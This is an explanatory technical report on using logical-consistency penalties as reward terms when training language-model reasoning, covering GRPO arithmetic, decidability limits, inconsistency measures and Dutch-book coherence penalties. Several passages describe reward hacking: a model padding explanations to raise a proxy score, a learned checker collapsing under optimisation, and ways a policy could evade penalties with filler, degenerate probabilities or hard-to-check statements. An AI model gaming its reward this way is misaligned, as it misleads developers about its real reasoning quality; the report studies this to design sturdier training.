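# Logical-consistency penalties for AI reasoning: whether they can be computed and relied on in training

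## What a consistency penalty is and what it is meant to measure

A consistency penalty is a number that a training procedure subtracts from a language model's reward when the model's written reasoning scores badly on some measure of logical quality. It is meant to train models to reason well, not only to give good answers. It can do this only if the score can be computed millions of times and keeps measuring good reasoning as the model learns to raise its score.

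A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. On a hard question, current models usually write out intermediate steps before they answer. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, distinguish the query, the trace of steps and the answer. The trace is also called the reasoning path. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention. Simple methods split the trace at sentences or blank lines, so the size of a step varies with the model's writing style, and so does any penalty that averages over steps.

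### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, introduces it as learning by interaction: a system acts, receives a number, and shifts toward the actions that brought higher numbers. For a language model answering a question, the action is a complete response. The model in training is the policy, which mathematically is a probability distribution over the texts it may write. The probability of a response y to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

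π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Training adjusts these probabilities so that well-rewarded responses become likelier. Nobody has to show the model a worked solution.

In mathematics, the usual reward is based on whether the final answer matches a reference answer known to be correct. This is called a ground-truth reward. The company DeepSeek trained a model this way in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), adding only a reward for placing the reasoning between prescribed tags. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

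A consistency penalty enters as a second term:

R = T − λP

T is the task reward, P is the penalty, and λ (lambda) is a non-negative weight that the developers choose. Some methods instead add a bonus for good reasoning. *StaRPO* (Zhang, Mo and colleagues, 2026), for example, adds two weighted measures of how steadily a reasoning path proceeds. Under its update rule, a bonus of S has the same effect as a penalty of 1 − S, because the two rewards differ only by a constant, which the rule cancels.

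That rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek also used. The policy writes several responses to the same question, and each response receives its reward R. The algorithm then calculates an "advantage" for each one:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes a response more probable in future and a negative one makes it less probable, within limits on how far the policy may move in one update. A response counts as good or bad only in comparison with the others for the same question. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the source of the reward, which defines what training favours, from the optimiser, which determines how far the policy moves toward it. GRPO processes P in the same way whether it is designed well or badly.

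Suppose the policy writes four responses, A to D, to one question. A and B reach the right answer and have penalties of 0.2 and 0.8. C and D do not reach it and have penalties of 0 and 0.9.

| Response | T | P | R at λ = 0.5 | Advantage | R at λ = 2 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | +1.22 | 0.6 | +1.18 |
| B (right) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.64 | −0.6 | −0.17 |
| C (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | +0.51 |
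| D (wrong) | 0 | 0.9 | −0.45 | −1.36 | −1.8 | −1.52 |

Without a penalty, A and B would each have an advantage of +1 and C and D would each have −1, so the update would reinforce A's consistent reasoning and B's inconsistent reasoning equally. At λ = 0.5, both right responses still rank above both wrong ones, but A gains more than B. At λ = 2, B's reward falls to −0.6, below C's 0, so the update makes the policy more likely to write like the wrong response C and less likely to write like the right response B. B and C tie at λ = 1.25, where 1 − 0.8λ equals zero. More generally, if T is either 0 or 1 and P lies between 0 and 1, any λ below 1 keeps every right response above every wrong one in its group.

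A small λ does not always keep the penalty's influence small. When all four responses are wrong, T is the same for each, so their values of R differ only through λP. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels λ, and a penalty with weight 0.01 affects the policy exactly as much as one with weight 10. On difficult questions, most groups contain no right answer, and in those groups the policy learns only from the penalty.

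Zhang and colleagues count this as a benefit, since a group of uniformly wrong responses otherwise gives the policy nothing to learn from. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, warns that bonuses for good-looking steps on wrong answers can distort training. It therefore centres the step scores of wrong answers on their own average, so that the scores rank wrong answers against one another without raising their rewards as a group. Dropping T is riskier still. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a small model trained only on step rewards often produced reasoning that was plausible line by line but contradictory as a whole.

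Adding a term to the reward can reduce accuracy, even if the term looks harmless. DeepSeek later added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, to stop its model from mixing English and Chinese, and reported that performance fell slightly.

### Five properties that P might measure

"Logical quality" can mean at least five things.

*A true answer.* A model that must multiply 7 by 8 writes 56. It may have guessed.

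Statements are consistent if they can all be true at once. "The train left before noon" and "the train left at ten in the morning" are consistent, though both would be false if the train never ran.

A reasoning step is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. For example, "Every box in the room is red; this box is in the room; so this box is red" is valid. It is still valid if the boxes are actually blue, even though the first premise is then false.

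Reasoning is sound when its steps are valid and its premises are true, which guarantees a true conclusion. An example is "Seven is greater than five, and five is greater than three, so seven is greater than three." Soundness is the only one of the five properties that guarantees any of the others.

Suppose a model writes out a long division and then gives the quotient. If it would have given the same number with the division deleted, the division did not produce the answer.

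An argument can be consistent and valid and still reach a false conclusion. Here is a variation on an example from Lee and Hockenmaier: Einstein was born in 1879; he died 86 years later; so he died in 1965. The statements are consistent and the step is valid, but Einstein died in 1955. Neither a penalty on inconsistency nor a penalty on invalid steps would catch the error, because catching it requires a fact about Einstein that logic cannot supply.

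*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the reverse case, in which an invalid step leads to a correct answer. A solver simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the 6s and gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, but the correct value is 1/3. The task reward for 16/64 is 1 because the answer is right, so only a penalty on invalid steps would register the error.

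Unlike the other four properties, the last cannot be measured from the text alone, because two models could write the same path word for word while only one of them depends on it. Measuring this property requires an intervention, such as cutting the path short and checking whether the answer changes.

Published work does not always separate validity from consistency. Lee and Hockenmaier sort existing criteria into groundedness (does the step agree with the information given?), validity, coherence (do earlier steps supply what this one needs?) and utility (does the step help to reach the right answer?). They found that some researchers call a step valid only if it follows from earlier steps, while others require only that it not contradict them. The looser standard tests only consistency, so a reasoning path could meet it by listing unrelated facts.

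### What an answer check leaves out

A ground-truth reward covers only the first property. Mang and colleagues examined correct answers from a small model trained on such a reward and sorted the faulty reasoning they found into six types. In the most common type, with 34 cases, the model performs an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. In another type, the error happens not to affect the final answer. For example, the model finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for |x|. In a third type, which they call "miracle steps", the model suddenly produces the correct expression after a confused derivation.

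Each of these paths earns a reward of 1, the same as a clean derivation, so training makes these paths more likely. The effect may be strongest where a model has already memorised the result. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without showing any steps, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other faults. They stress that this is a correlation and that memorisation is only a likely contributor.

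Larger models also reached right answers through bad reasoning. The same researchers tested them on 32 questions for which the small model's right answers had all rested on bad reasoning. They found such faults in 4 of 29 cases for GPT-5 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini, both models from 2025. Selecting questions this way overstates the general rate. Still, Lee and Hockenmaier cite a figure of 51.8% for invalid paths with correct answers on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

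Some tasks, such as writing a proof, have no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models rewarded for their final answers during training often wrote invalid proofs and often declared incorrect proofs valid.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often checking only a model's answer favors the worse of two explanations. The paper uses access-control rules, which allow or block a request based on ten features. These rules are simple enough that a program can list exactly which features decided each case and score a model's explanation against them. When two explanations differed in quality, a check on the allow-or-block answer alone ranked the worse one higher 50.4% of the time, no better than chance.

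A consistency penalty is meant to supply the missing information, which answer-only training does not reliably provide. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that on 19 of 40 tasks, a model's answers came to depend less on its written steps during such training.

### Two tests for a score

To be practical, any candidate for P must be computable at the scale of training. In DeepSeek's run, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million reasoning paths, with a length limit of 32,768 tokens that later doubled. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, cites a comparison in which a scoring model that outputs a single number takes under a tenth of a second per task, while one that writes a critique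 first takes more than ten seconds. At those speeds, scoring 5.3 million paths one at a time would take about six days with the first model and about 20 months with the second. Parallel hardware shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computation. Exact logical checking can require far more computation still, because in the worst case the amount grows steeply with the number of statements.

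The other test is whether the score still tracks the wanted property after the policy has trained to improve it. Every practical P is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the property people want. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a formal account. They start from a base policy, such as the model before this round of training, and call a score a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields a policy π that does worse than the base policy by the true measure:

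J(π, R_true) < J(π_base, R_true)

where J is the average reward a policy earns. In looser usage, reward hacking is any rise in the measured reward that does not improve what the reward was meant to measure.

One of their examples is a traffic controller. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys because the two are correlated among ordinary drivers, but a controller trained to maximise speed can find behaviour no ordinary driver shows. In their experiments the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below its starting level. Arunkumar and colleagues observed the same thing in written explanations. They rewarded a model for citing enough features to settle each decision, and it learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three were decisive. The proxy ended at 0.940, while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

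Much of the evidence for particular scores comes from using them to choose among a model's answers without changing the model. A developer samples N finished answers and uses the score to pick one. Liu and colleagues treat this selection separately from training. One difference is that choosing among N samples can raise the probability of any given text at most N-fold, while training has no such limit. If a model writes some absurd but high-scoring text once in a million attempts, picking the best of 16 returns it at most 16 times in a million. If training raises that probability by 1% per update, it grows roughly 21,000-fold over a thousand updates, and the model then writes the text about 2% of the time.

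Success at selection therefore shows that a score correlates with quality on the base policy's answers, which is the starting point of Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. It does not show whether that correlation persists once training changes the policy. Liu and colleagues report that models that score individual steps generally beat models that score whole responses at picking solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is much less clear. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested one learned answer-checker in both uses. The checker performed strongly on a fixed set of answers. As a training reward, it worked for about 450 iterations, after which its rewards diverged from an independent assessment by GPT-4o, accuracy dropped, and training collapsed.

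## How far logical consistency can be computed

The most direct way to compute P is to translate a reasoning path into a formal language and have a program check whether its statements can all be true together. Fixed rules determine the result, so the policy has no learned judge to exploit, except whatever does the translating. The amount of computation needed depends on how much the formal language can express. For the most expressive languages, no program can decide consistency in every case.

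### From truth tables to arithmetic

Of the useful logical languages, propositional logic takes the least computation to check. It joins simple statements with "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", without analysing what is inside them. A set of such statements is consistent if at least one assignment of true and false to the simple statements makes every statement in the set true. A program can try every assignment, but n simple statements have 2ⁿ assignments, which is about a thousand for 10 statements, a billion for 30 and 10³⁰ for 100.

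Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that this problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a program can check a proof of a "yes" quickly, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Complete" means that every other problem in the class can be converted quickly into this one. No known method avoids exponential growth on the hardest cases, so computing an inconsistency penalty can exceed any fixed time limit on some paths. A consistent path, however, always has a short proof of its consistency, which is an assignment of truth values that makes all its statements true.

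A penalty on invalid steps needs a test of entailment, which is whether the premises force the conclusion. To test a step, a program adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and checks the enlarged set for consistency. The step is valid exactly when that set is inconsistent. A single assignment of truth values that makes the premises true and the conclusion false shows that a step is invalid, but a valid step may have no short proof. Testing for entailment is coNP-complete, which means that the opposite problem, testing whether a step is invalid, is NP-complete.

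Training runs have to limit the time spent on each check, so developers must decide how to score checks that do not finish. If unfinished checks count as passes, the model can lower its penalty by writing statements that are hard to check. If they count as faults, the model is penalized for difficult reasoning even when it is valid.

First-order logic adds "every", "some" and relations between objects, which most mathematical arguments need. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is valid (true under every interpretation of its terms). A program that works through all proofs in order will eventually find a proof of any valid sentence, but if the sentence is not valid, the search may never end. If a checker has run for an hour without finding a proof, the step may be invalid or the proof may simply be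 long, and there is no general formula for when it is safe to stop. One way around this is for the model to write a formal proof, which a program can check quickly.

Arithmetic sets a further limit. Peano arithmetic is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers, with addition, multiplication and proof by induction. A completion of it adds, for every sentence of arithmetic, either that sentence or its negation. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it has consistent completions, but work by Kurt Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser in the 1930s implies that no program can generate one. A language model run with fixed settings is a program, so if it had to answer yes or no to every question in arithmetic, its answers would somewhere contradict the axioms or one another, although the contradiction might emerge only from a long derivation that combined many answers. Training therefore could not bring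 a penalty for such contradictions to zero over all of arithmetic. The result does not rule out a zero penalty on a particular training set, because any finite list of questions has a consistent list of answers.

### Why short paths are usually manageable

These results describe how computing time grows on the hardest inputs, but a reasoning path is usually short. There are about a million ways to assign true or false to twenty simple statements, and an ordinary computer can try them all in a fraction of a second. Many arguments are much easier to check than the worst case. If every statement is a plain fact or a rule of the form "if these facts hold, so does that one", a program can check the set in time proportional to its length.

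SAT solvers can check larger sets. They search for a satisfying assignment and rule out large groups of assignments at once. *Comparison of SAT-Based and ASP-Based Algorithms for Inconsistency Measurement* (Kuhlmann, Gessler and colleagues, 2023) lists hardware verification and cryptanalysis among their uses, and both involve far larger problems than a page of reasoning. At a millisecond per path, checking the roughly 5.3 million paths in DeepSeek's run would take one processor about an hour and a half.

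Producing the formulas is harder. Suppose a path contains "the train left before noon" and, ten lines later, "the train left at two in the afternoon". If the translation turns these into two unrelated simple statements, no solver will find a conflict, because the formulas don't state that two in the afternoon is not before noon. Someone has to supply that background knowledge, and an error in the translation can create false contradictions as easily as it can hide real ones.

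### Faults that no pair of statements contains

Comparing statements two at a time, without the formulas, takes less computation but misses some of the simplest errors. For example, "A", "if A then B" and "not B" cannot all be true, even though any two of them are consistent.

| Pair | An assignment that makes both true |
|---|---|
| A; if A then B | A true, B true |
| A; not B | A true, B false |
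| if A then B; not B | A false, B false |

No assignment works for all three, since the first two statements force B to be true and the third says that it is false.

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) proves that such sets exist at every scale. Its construction amounts to placing N people in N − 1 rooms and stating, for each pair of people, that they are in different rooms. Any two of these statements can be true together, but they cannot all be true, because at least two people must share a room. With ten people and nine rooms there are 45 statements, and a checker that tested every group of 44 would still find no conflict, because the two people in the omitted statement could share a room.

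Thirty statements form 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and about a billion subsets. A solver can check all thirty statements at once instead of going through the subsets, because if the full set is consistent, so is every subset. The number of subsets matters when the checker can compare only a few statements at a time, or when the developers want to know which statements cause the conflict.

*Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) defines a score called "Local Logical Coherence". A small classifier labels each pair of consecutive sentences in a response as entailment, neutral or contradiction, and the score is 1 minus the average share of pairs labelled as contradictions. In a thirty-sentence response, this checks only 29 of the 435 possible pairs. The three-statement example above would pass even if the classifier were perfect. Real classifiers also make mistakes,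 and the paper cites earlier work in which scores of this type had a correlation of at most 0.453 with human judgments.

Şenol and colleagues tested seven models on 975 questions. Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, had the highest coherence score, 0.860, and the lowest accuracy, 0.426. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest accuracy, 0.783, and a coherence score of 0.836. Across the 28 combinations of model and benchmark, the coherence score had no significant correlation with accuracy. That comparison does not establish whether the score can separate a single model's good responses from its bad ones, as a training reward would have to. Şenol and colleagues warn that a high score means only that the classifier detected no local contradiction, and is not evidence of sound reasoning.

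They propose the score for evaluation. If it were used as a training penalty, the policy could avoid the penalty by giving up step-by-step reasoning, because a one-sentence response scores 1.0 by convention. It could also place an unrelated sentence between two that contradict each other.

### Measuring how inconsistent a set is

A yes-or-no verdict also provides little training signal. If every response in a group contains a contradiction, they all receive the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't favor a response with one contradiction over a response with ten. Logicians have developed graded alternatives for knowledge bases, which are collections of formal statements that a computer reasons from. Kuhlmann and colleagues define an inconsistency measure as any function that assigns each knowledge base a non-negative number or infinity, and assigns zero exactly when the base is consistent.

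That definition leaves a lot open, as their own example shows. One knowledge base contains three statements: "it is cloudy", "it is not cloudy" and "it is sunny". Another contains "it is not both cloudy and sunny", "it is cloudy or sunny" and "it is sunny exactly when it is cloudy". The conflict in the first knowledge base is obvious, but it doesn't involve "it is sunny". The conflict in the second is harder to spot and involves all three statements, so none of them is safe to keep.

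The contension measure, one of six that they study, uses a logic with a third truth value, "both". It counts the smallest number of simple statements that must take this value so that no statement in the base is false. Each weather report scores 1, because giving "cloudy" the value "both" is enough. A measure that counted the statements involved in a conflict would give 2 and 3. Logic does not determine which measure better reflects bad reasoning, and a developer who picks one is choosing which faults training will push the policy hardest to remove.

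Computing these measures is not much harder in practice than checking consistency. For the contension measure, a program can use a solver to test whether k uses of "both" are enough, then raise or lower k. With thirty simple statements, five such tests are always enough to find the answer. In the experiments by Kuhlmann and colleagues, SAT-based methods were clearly faster than naive search for all six measures, and methods based on answer set programming, a related technique for solving logical constraints, were faster still. Other measures in the literature belong to a higher complexity class and would be less suitable for training.

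A count needs adjusting for length, since longer paths have more room for contradictions. A natural adjustment, dividing by the number of statements, would let the policy lower its score by adding harmless filler, much as the model trained by Arunkumar and colleagues padded its explanations with unnecessary features.

### Penalising incoherent probabilities

Much reasoning deals in degrees of confidence, and its consistency depends on whether the probabilities are coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. In 1937, the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti connected coherence with betting. Suppose someone who gives an event probability 0.7 will buy or sell, for 0.7, a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. De Finetti's theorem is that a finite set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no combination of bets at those prices guarantees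 a loss. A combination that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes to use the size of the best Dutch book as a training penalty. The developers choose a set of atoms, meaning complete and mutually exclusive descriptions of what might happen, and define events as combinations of atoms. The model gives a probability pᵢ for each event Eᵢ. An imaginary bettor then chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, positive to buy tickets and negative to sell them. The penalty is

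L(p) = max over b of [ min over atoms ω of Σᵢ bᵢ (1[Eᵢ occurs in ω] − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The inner minimum is the bettor's worst-case profit, and the outer maximum is the largest such profit over all allowed stakes. Without the limit on total stakes, the bettor could multiply any guaranteed profit indefinitely. The whole calculation is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

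Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and "not A" a probability of 0.5. The total is 1.2, so the bettor sells half a ticket on each and collects 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. Exactly one of the two events occurs, so the bettor pays out 0.50 and makes a profit of 0.10 either way.

No other stakes do better. If A had a true probability of 0.6, the bettor's expected profit would be b₁(0.6 − 0.7) + b₂(0.4 − 0.5) = −0.1(b₁ + b₂), which is at most 0.1 when the stakes total no more than 1. The guaranteed profit cannot exceed the expected profit, so the penalty is exactly 0.1. For any event and its negation, the penalty is half the distance between the sum of the two probabilities and 1.

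A model that gives a probability of 0.9 to the false statement "Einstein died in 1965" and 0.1 to its negation gets no penalty, because the two probabilities add up to 1. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.05 and 0.90 is much closer to the truth but gets a penalty of 0.025.

Andrews says that coherence is not enough and that other training signals remain essential. A model can avoid the penalty without considering the question it is asked. If the developers use eight atoms, for example, the model can treat them as equally likely and give any event that covers three of them a probability of 3/8. Its forecasts of tomorrow's weather would then be perfectly coherent but use no information about the weather.

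The proposed penalty has practical advantages. It needs no reference answers, because the developers build the logical relations between events into the questions. It is also continuous, so a small violation brings a small penalty. Andrews also suggests describing the same event in several ways and penalising differences between the answers, and using a second model to search for questions on which the first is incoherent. The paper does not test the penalty in training. It cites experiments in which training made models' probabilities more coherent, but these used other methods.

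Philosophers dispute whether being open to a Dutch book makes a person irrational, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, the person can refuse to bet. A training penalty does not depend on settling that dispute, because the guaranteed loss can also measure how far the probabilities are from coherence. In *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, De Bona and Finger (2014) prove that if every probability may move by up to the same amount, the smallest such amount that restores coherence equals the largest guaranteed loss when total stakes are limited to 1. In the worked case, moving each probability by 0.1 gives 0.6 and 0.4.

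It can be hard to tell which statements are to blame for an inconsistency, even when the overall measure is clear. Suppose a model gives 0.55 to "A and B", 0.5 to "A without B" and 0.8 to A. The first two probabilities conflict because they add up to more than 1, and neither conflicts with the 0.8 on its own. If the 0.55 falls to 0.5, the first two no longer conflict with each other, but together they make A certain, which conflicts with the 0.8. A measure that originally left out the 0.8 would shrink towards zero as the 0.55 approached 0.5, then jump. De Bona and Finger prove that any measure must jump like this if it is zero only for consistent sets and ignores statements outside every minimal conflict. The betting loss takes all three probabilities together and falls smoothly from 0.083 to 0.067 over the same change.

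### The number of atoms

Andrews's linear program can be solved in time polynomial in the number of atoms and events. This takes little compute if the developers start with, say, 16 atoms and build the events from them. If the events come from a reasoning path instead, there can be far more atoms. When n events have no known logical relations, any combination of them might occur, so they generate 2ⁿ atoms, which is 1,024 for ten events and about a billion for thirty. The linear program then grows exponentially with the number of events, so it doesn't avoid the exponential computation of propositional logic.

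De Bona and Finger note that deciding whether a set of probabilities over logical formulas is coherent is NP-complete. But if m probabilities are coherent, some distribution that uses at most m + 1 atoms produces them, so almost all of the 2ⁿ atoms are unnecessary. Column generation therefore starts with a few atoms and adds another only when it would improve the solution. De Bona and Finger cite systems that handle thousands of probabilities this way.

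A penalty of this kind also needs a probability for each statement. Models seldom attach one to every line of their reasoning, so developers would have to query the model separately for each one. The probabilities it gives might not match the confidence with which it used those statements in its argument.

### Distance from coherence and accuracy

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, define incoherence directly as a distance. Given stated probabilities q, their measure finds the closest coherent probabilities p and adds up the differences:

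L*(q) = min over coherent p of Σᵢ ℓ(pᵢ, qᵢ)

Here ℓ is a function that is zero only when its two inputs are equal. With ℓ = 2(p − q)², if an event and its negation have stated probabilities q and q′, their incoherence is (q + q′ − 1)². For 0.7 and 0.5, the incoherence is 0.04, and the closest coherent pair is again 0.6 and 0.4.

The choice of ℓ affects how much each error counts. If a model gives an event and its negation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, or of 0.89 and 0.01, the total misses 1 by 0.1, so the squared measure is 0.01 and Andrews's penalty is 0.05 in both cases. In the second pair, however, the 0.89 implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, while the model puts that chance at 1%. Measures based on logarithms count errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses one that gives about 0.010 for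 the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

Hess and Levine describe a theorem by Predd and colleagues that supports the claim that coherence helps accuracy. For any scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts, replacing incoherent probabilities with the closest coherent ones improves the score whatever happens, provided that ℓ matches the rule. The Brier score, for example, adds up squared errors, so lower is better. Changing the probabilities of A and not-A from 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the score from 0.34 to 0.32 if A turns out true, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if A turns out false.

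The guarantee covers only a move to the closest coherent point, and a penalty does not require that move. The policy could also bring the penalty to zero by shifting to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for not-A, which would raise the Brier score to 1.62 if A were false.

Paleka and colleagues tested how consistency relates to accuracy in forecasting. Consistency checks are attractive there because the true answers may not be known for years. The researchers asked language models for probabilities on logically related questions and applied ten rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate, but the strength of the relation varied by rule. Some checks on conditional probabilities had correlations above 0.9 with accuracy, while others provided little signal.

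They then built a forecaster that corrected a model's probabilities by asking it related questions and removing the opportunities for guaranteed profit. Its forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but not on other rules, and they did not become more accurate. The correction was applied when the model answered and did not change the model itself, so this result weakens the case for a training penalty but does not test one directly. The original correlation was between different forecasters, and it may exist because whatever makes a forecaster good also makes it consistent. In that case, forcing a weaker forecaster to be consistent would not give it the ability it lacks.

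### Uncertainty about mathematics

The betting approach works best for events like tomorrow's weather, where every atom on the list is a real possibility. In mathematics, the list may already contain the answer. Suppose a model gives "91 is prime" a probability of 0.5 because it has not yet tried any divisors. The penalty can be zero if the developers include an atom in which 91 is prime, but it is 0.5 if they leave that atom out because 91 is 7 × 13. Leaving it out turns the penalty into a check of the model's answer, which requires the developers to do the arithmetic first.

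Full coherence requires assigning probability 1 to every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has no idea whether a complicated sentence is a logical truth. Assigning it 0.5 seems reasonable, but if the sentence is a logical truth, any probability below 1 exposes them to a guaranteed loss on bets. A penalty based on full coherence would therefore penalize a model for expressing uncertainty about a logical truth it had not yet worked out.

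*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offers the most developed theory of how a reasoner with limited time should handle this. It treats the probability of each mathematical sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The reasoner updates its prices each day as a slow process of deduction proves new theorems. It is a "logical inductor" if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. This condition is weaker than de Finetti's, which rules out every Dutch book, including those that depend on facts nobody has proved.

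They also give an algorithm that meets it. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing list of traders, each with a fixed budget, into one large trader. It then searches by brute force for prices at which that trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n. The large trader's total gain therefore never exceeds 1, so neither it nor any trader within it makes unlimited profits.

The resulting probabilities have many of the properties that a good consistency score would reward. Over time they converge to coherent values. They also reflect patterns before those patterns are proved. If nobody has an efficient way to predict the distant digits of π, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular distant digit is 7. This does not contradict the result about Peano arithmetic, because the algorithm computes only successive approximations and never the final coherent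 probabilities.

The difficulty for training is how long a method takes to become consistent. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) points out that coherence in the limit places no constraint on any particular finite stage. A method could give a theorem arbitrary probabilities until it found a proof, then switch to 1. Logical inductors do better, since they must also learn efficiently recognisable patterns in a timely way, but their guarantees are still about long-run behaviour. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every provable sentence, a day after which its probability will stay close to 1. Such a program could be used to decide which sentences are provable, which is impossible for theories as strong as Peano arithmetic. They call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

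A training run has to score a model after a limited number of updates, using the probabilities the model states at that point. The part of the theory that applies to training is the idea of testing beliefs against a limited set of efficient strategies. Andrews's second model, which would look for questions that expose incoherence, would do this on a small scale and could penalise only the inconsistencies it found.

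## Training a model to agree with its own statements

A model can be trained with a loss, which is a smooth function of its probabilities. The training procedure calculates how a small change to each of the model's weights, its internal numbers, would alter the loss, and then adjusts the weights to reduce it. A solver can find a contradiction, but its yes-or-no output doesn't indicate which way to change the weights.

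### Turning rules into a loss

*Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) builds a loss from logical rules. The method asks a model yes-or-no questions such as "Is an albatross a bird?" and treats the probability of "yes" as the model's degree of belief in the statement. Without special training, models give contradictory answers to such questions. Meta's Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

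The method takes a list of facts, each marked true or false, and a list of rules that connect them. For each rule, it calculates the probability that the model's answers satisfy the rule. Consider "if a daffodil is a flower, then a daffodil is mortal". Let p be the probability of "yes" to "Is a daffodil a flower?" and q the probability of "yes" to "Is a daffodil mortal?" Of the four possible pairs of answers, only "yes, no" breaks the rule, so

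P(rule holds) = pq + (1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p(1 − q)

loss = −log P(rule holds)

If the model assigns probability p = 0.9 to daffodils being flowers and q = 0.6 to the statement this implies under the rule, the rule holds with probability 0.64 and the loss is 0.45. Raising q to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.09. Lowering p to 0.1 cuts it further, to 0.04, so a model could satisfy the rule by denying that daffodils are flowers. A second version of the loss prevents this by also requiring the first answer to match a reference answer from the list of facts. The probability of meeting both requirements is pq, or 0.54, and the loss falls only if p or q rises.

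The number of answer combinations to add up grows exponentially with the number of facts a rule connects. Calanzone and colleagues use a compiler to translate each rule into a compact network of additions and multiplications that computes the exact sum. On their main dataset, compiling a rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds.

Because the formula multiplies the probabilities as if the answers were independent, it penalises a model for being unsure even when its probabilities are coherent. Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.3. These probabilities are coherent, so the betting-loss penalty would be zero. Under the independence assumption, however, the probability that exactly one of the two is true is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, which gives a loss of 0.54. The loss reaches zero only when the model is certain that one statement is true and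 the other is false. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption can bias what a model learns.

They first tested the method on Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, using facts about everyday things such as animals and plants. They measured how often the model followed a rule when it accepted the rule's first part. The original model did so 83% of the time. Correcting its answers afterwards with an external solver raised the figure to 91%, and training with the new loss raised it to 99%. Ordinary training on the same facts lowered it to 72%, because about 90% of the facts in the dataset are false and the model learned to answer "false" to almost everything. The new loss had no advantage over ordinary training when more data was available. Both reached 98% when trained on 75% of a larger set of facts.

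The gains can be narrow, as they were for the larger Llama 2 models. Factual accuracy here is an F1 score, which falls when the model fails to accept true statements or accepts false ones.

| Model | Factual accuracy | Implications respected | Different answers to a statement and its negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
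| Llama 2 7B, trained on implications | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on implications and negations | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model trained only on implications got nearly every fact right, but it gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99% of the time. Training on negation rules as well fixed this but made the model less accurate on the facts. Both trained models were worse than the original at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, a measure of that error, rose by about 28% with implications alone and about 19% with both kinds of rule, although the researchers judge that fluency did not suffer. They advise training on the kinds of rule that the task will involve, and on all of them when in doubt.

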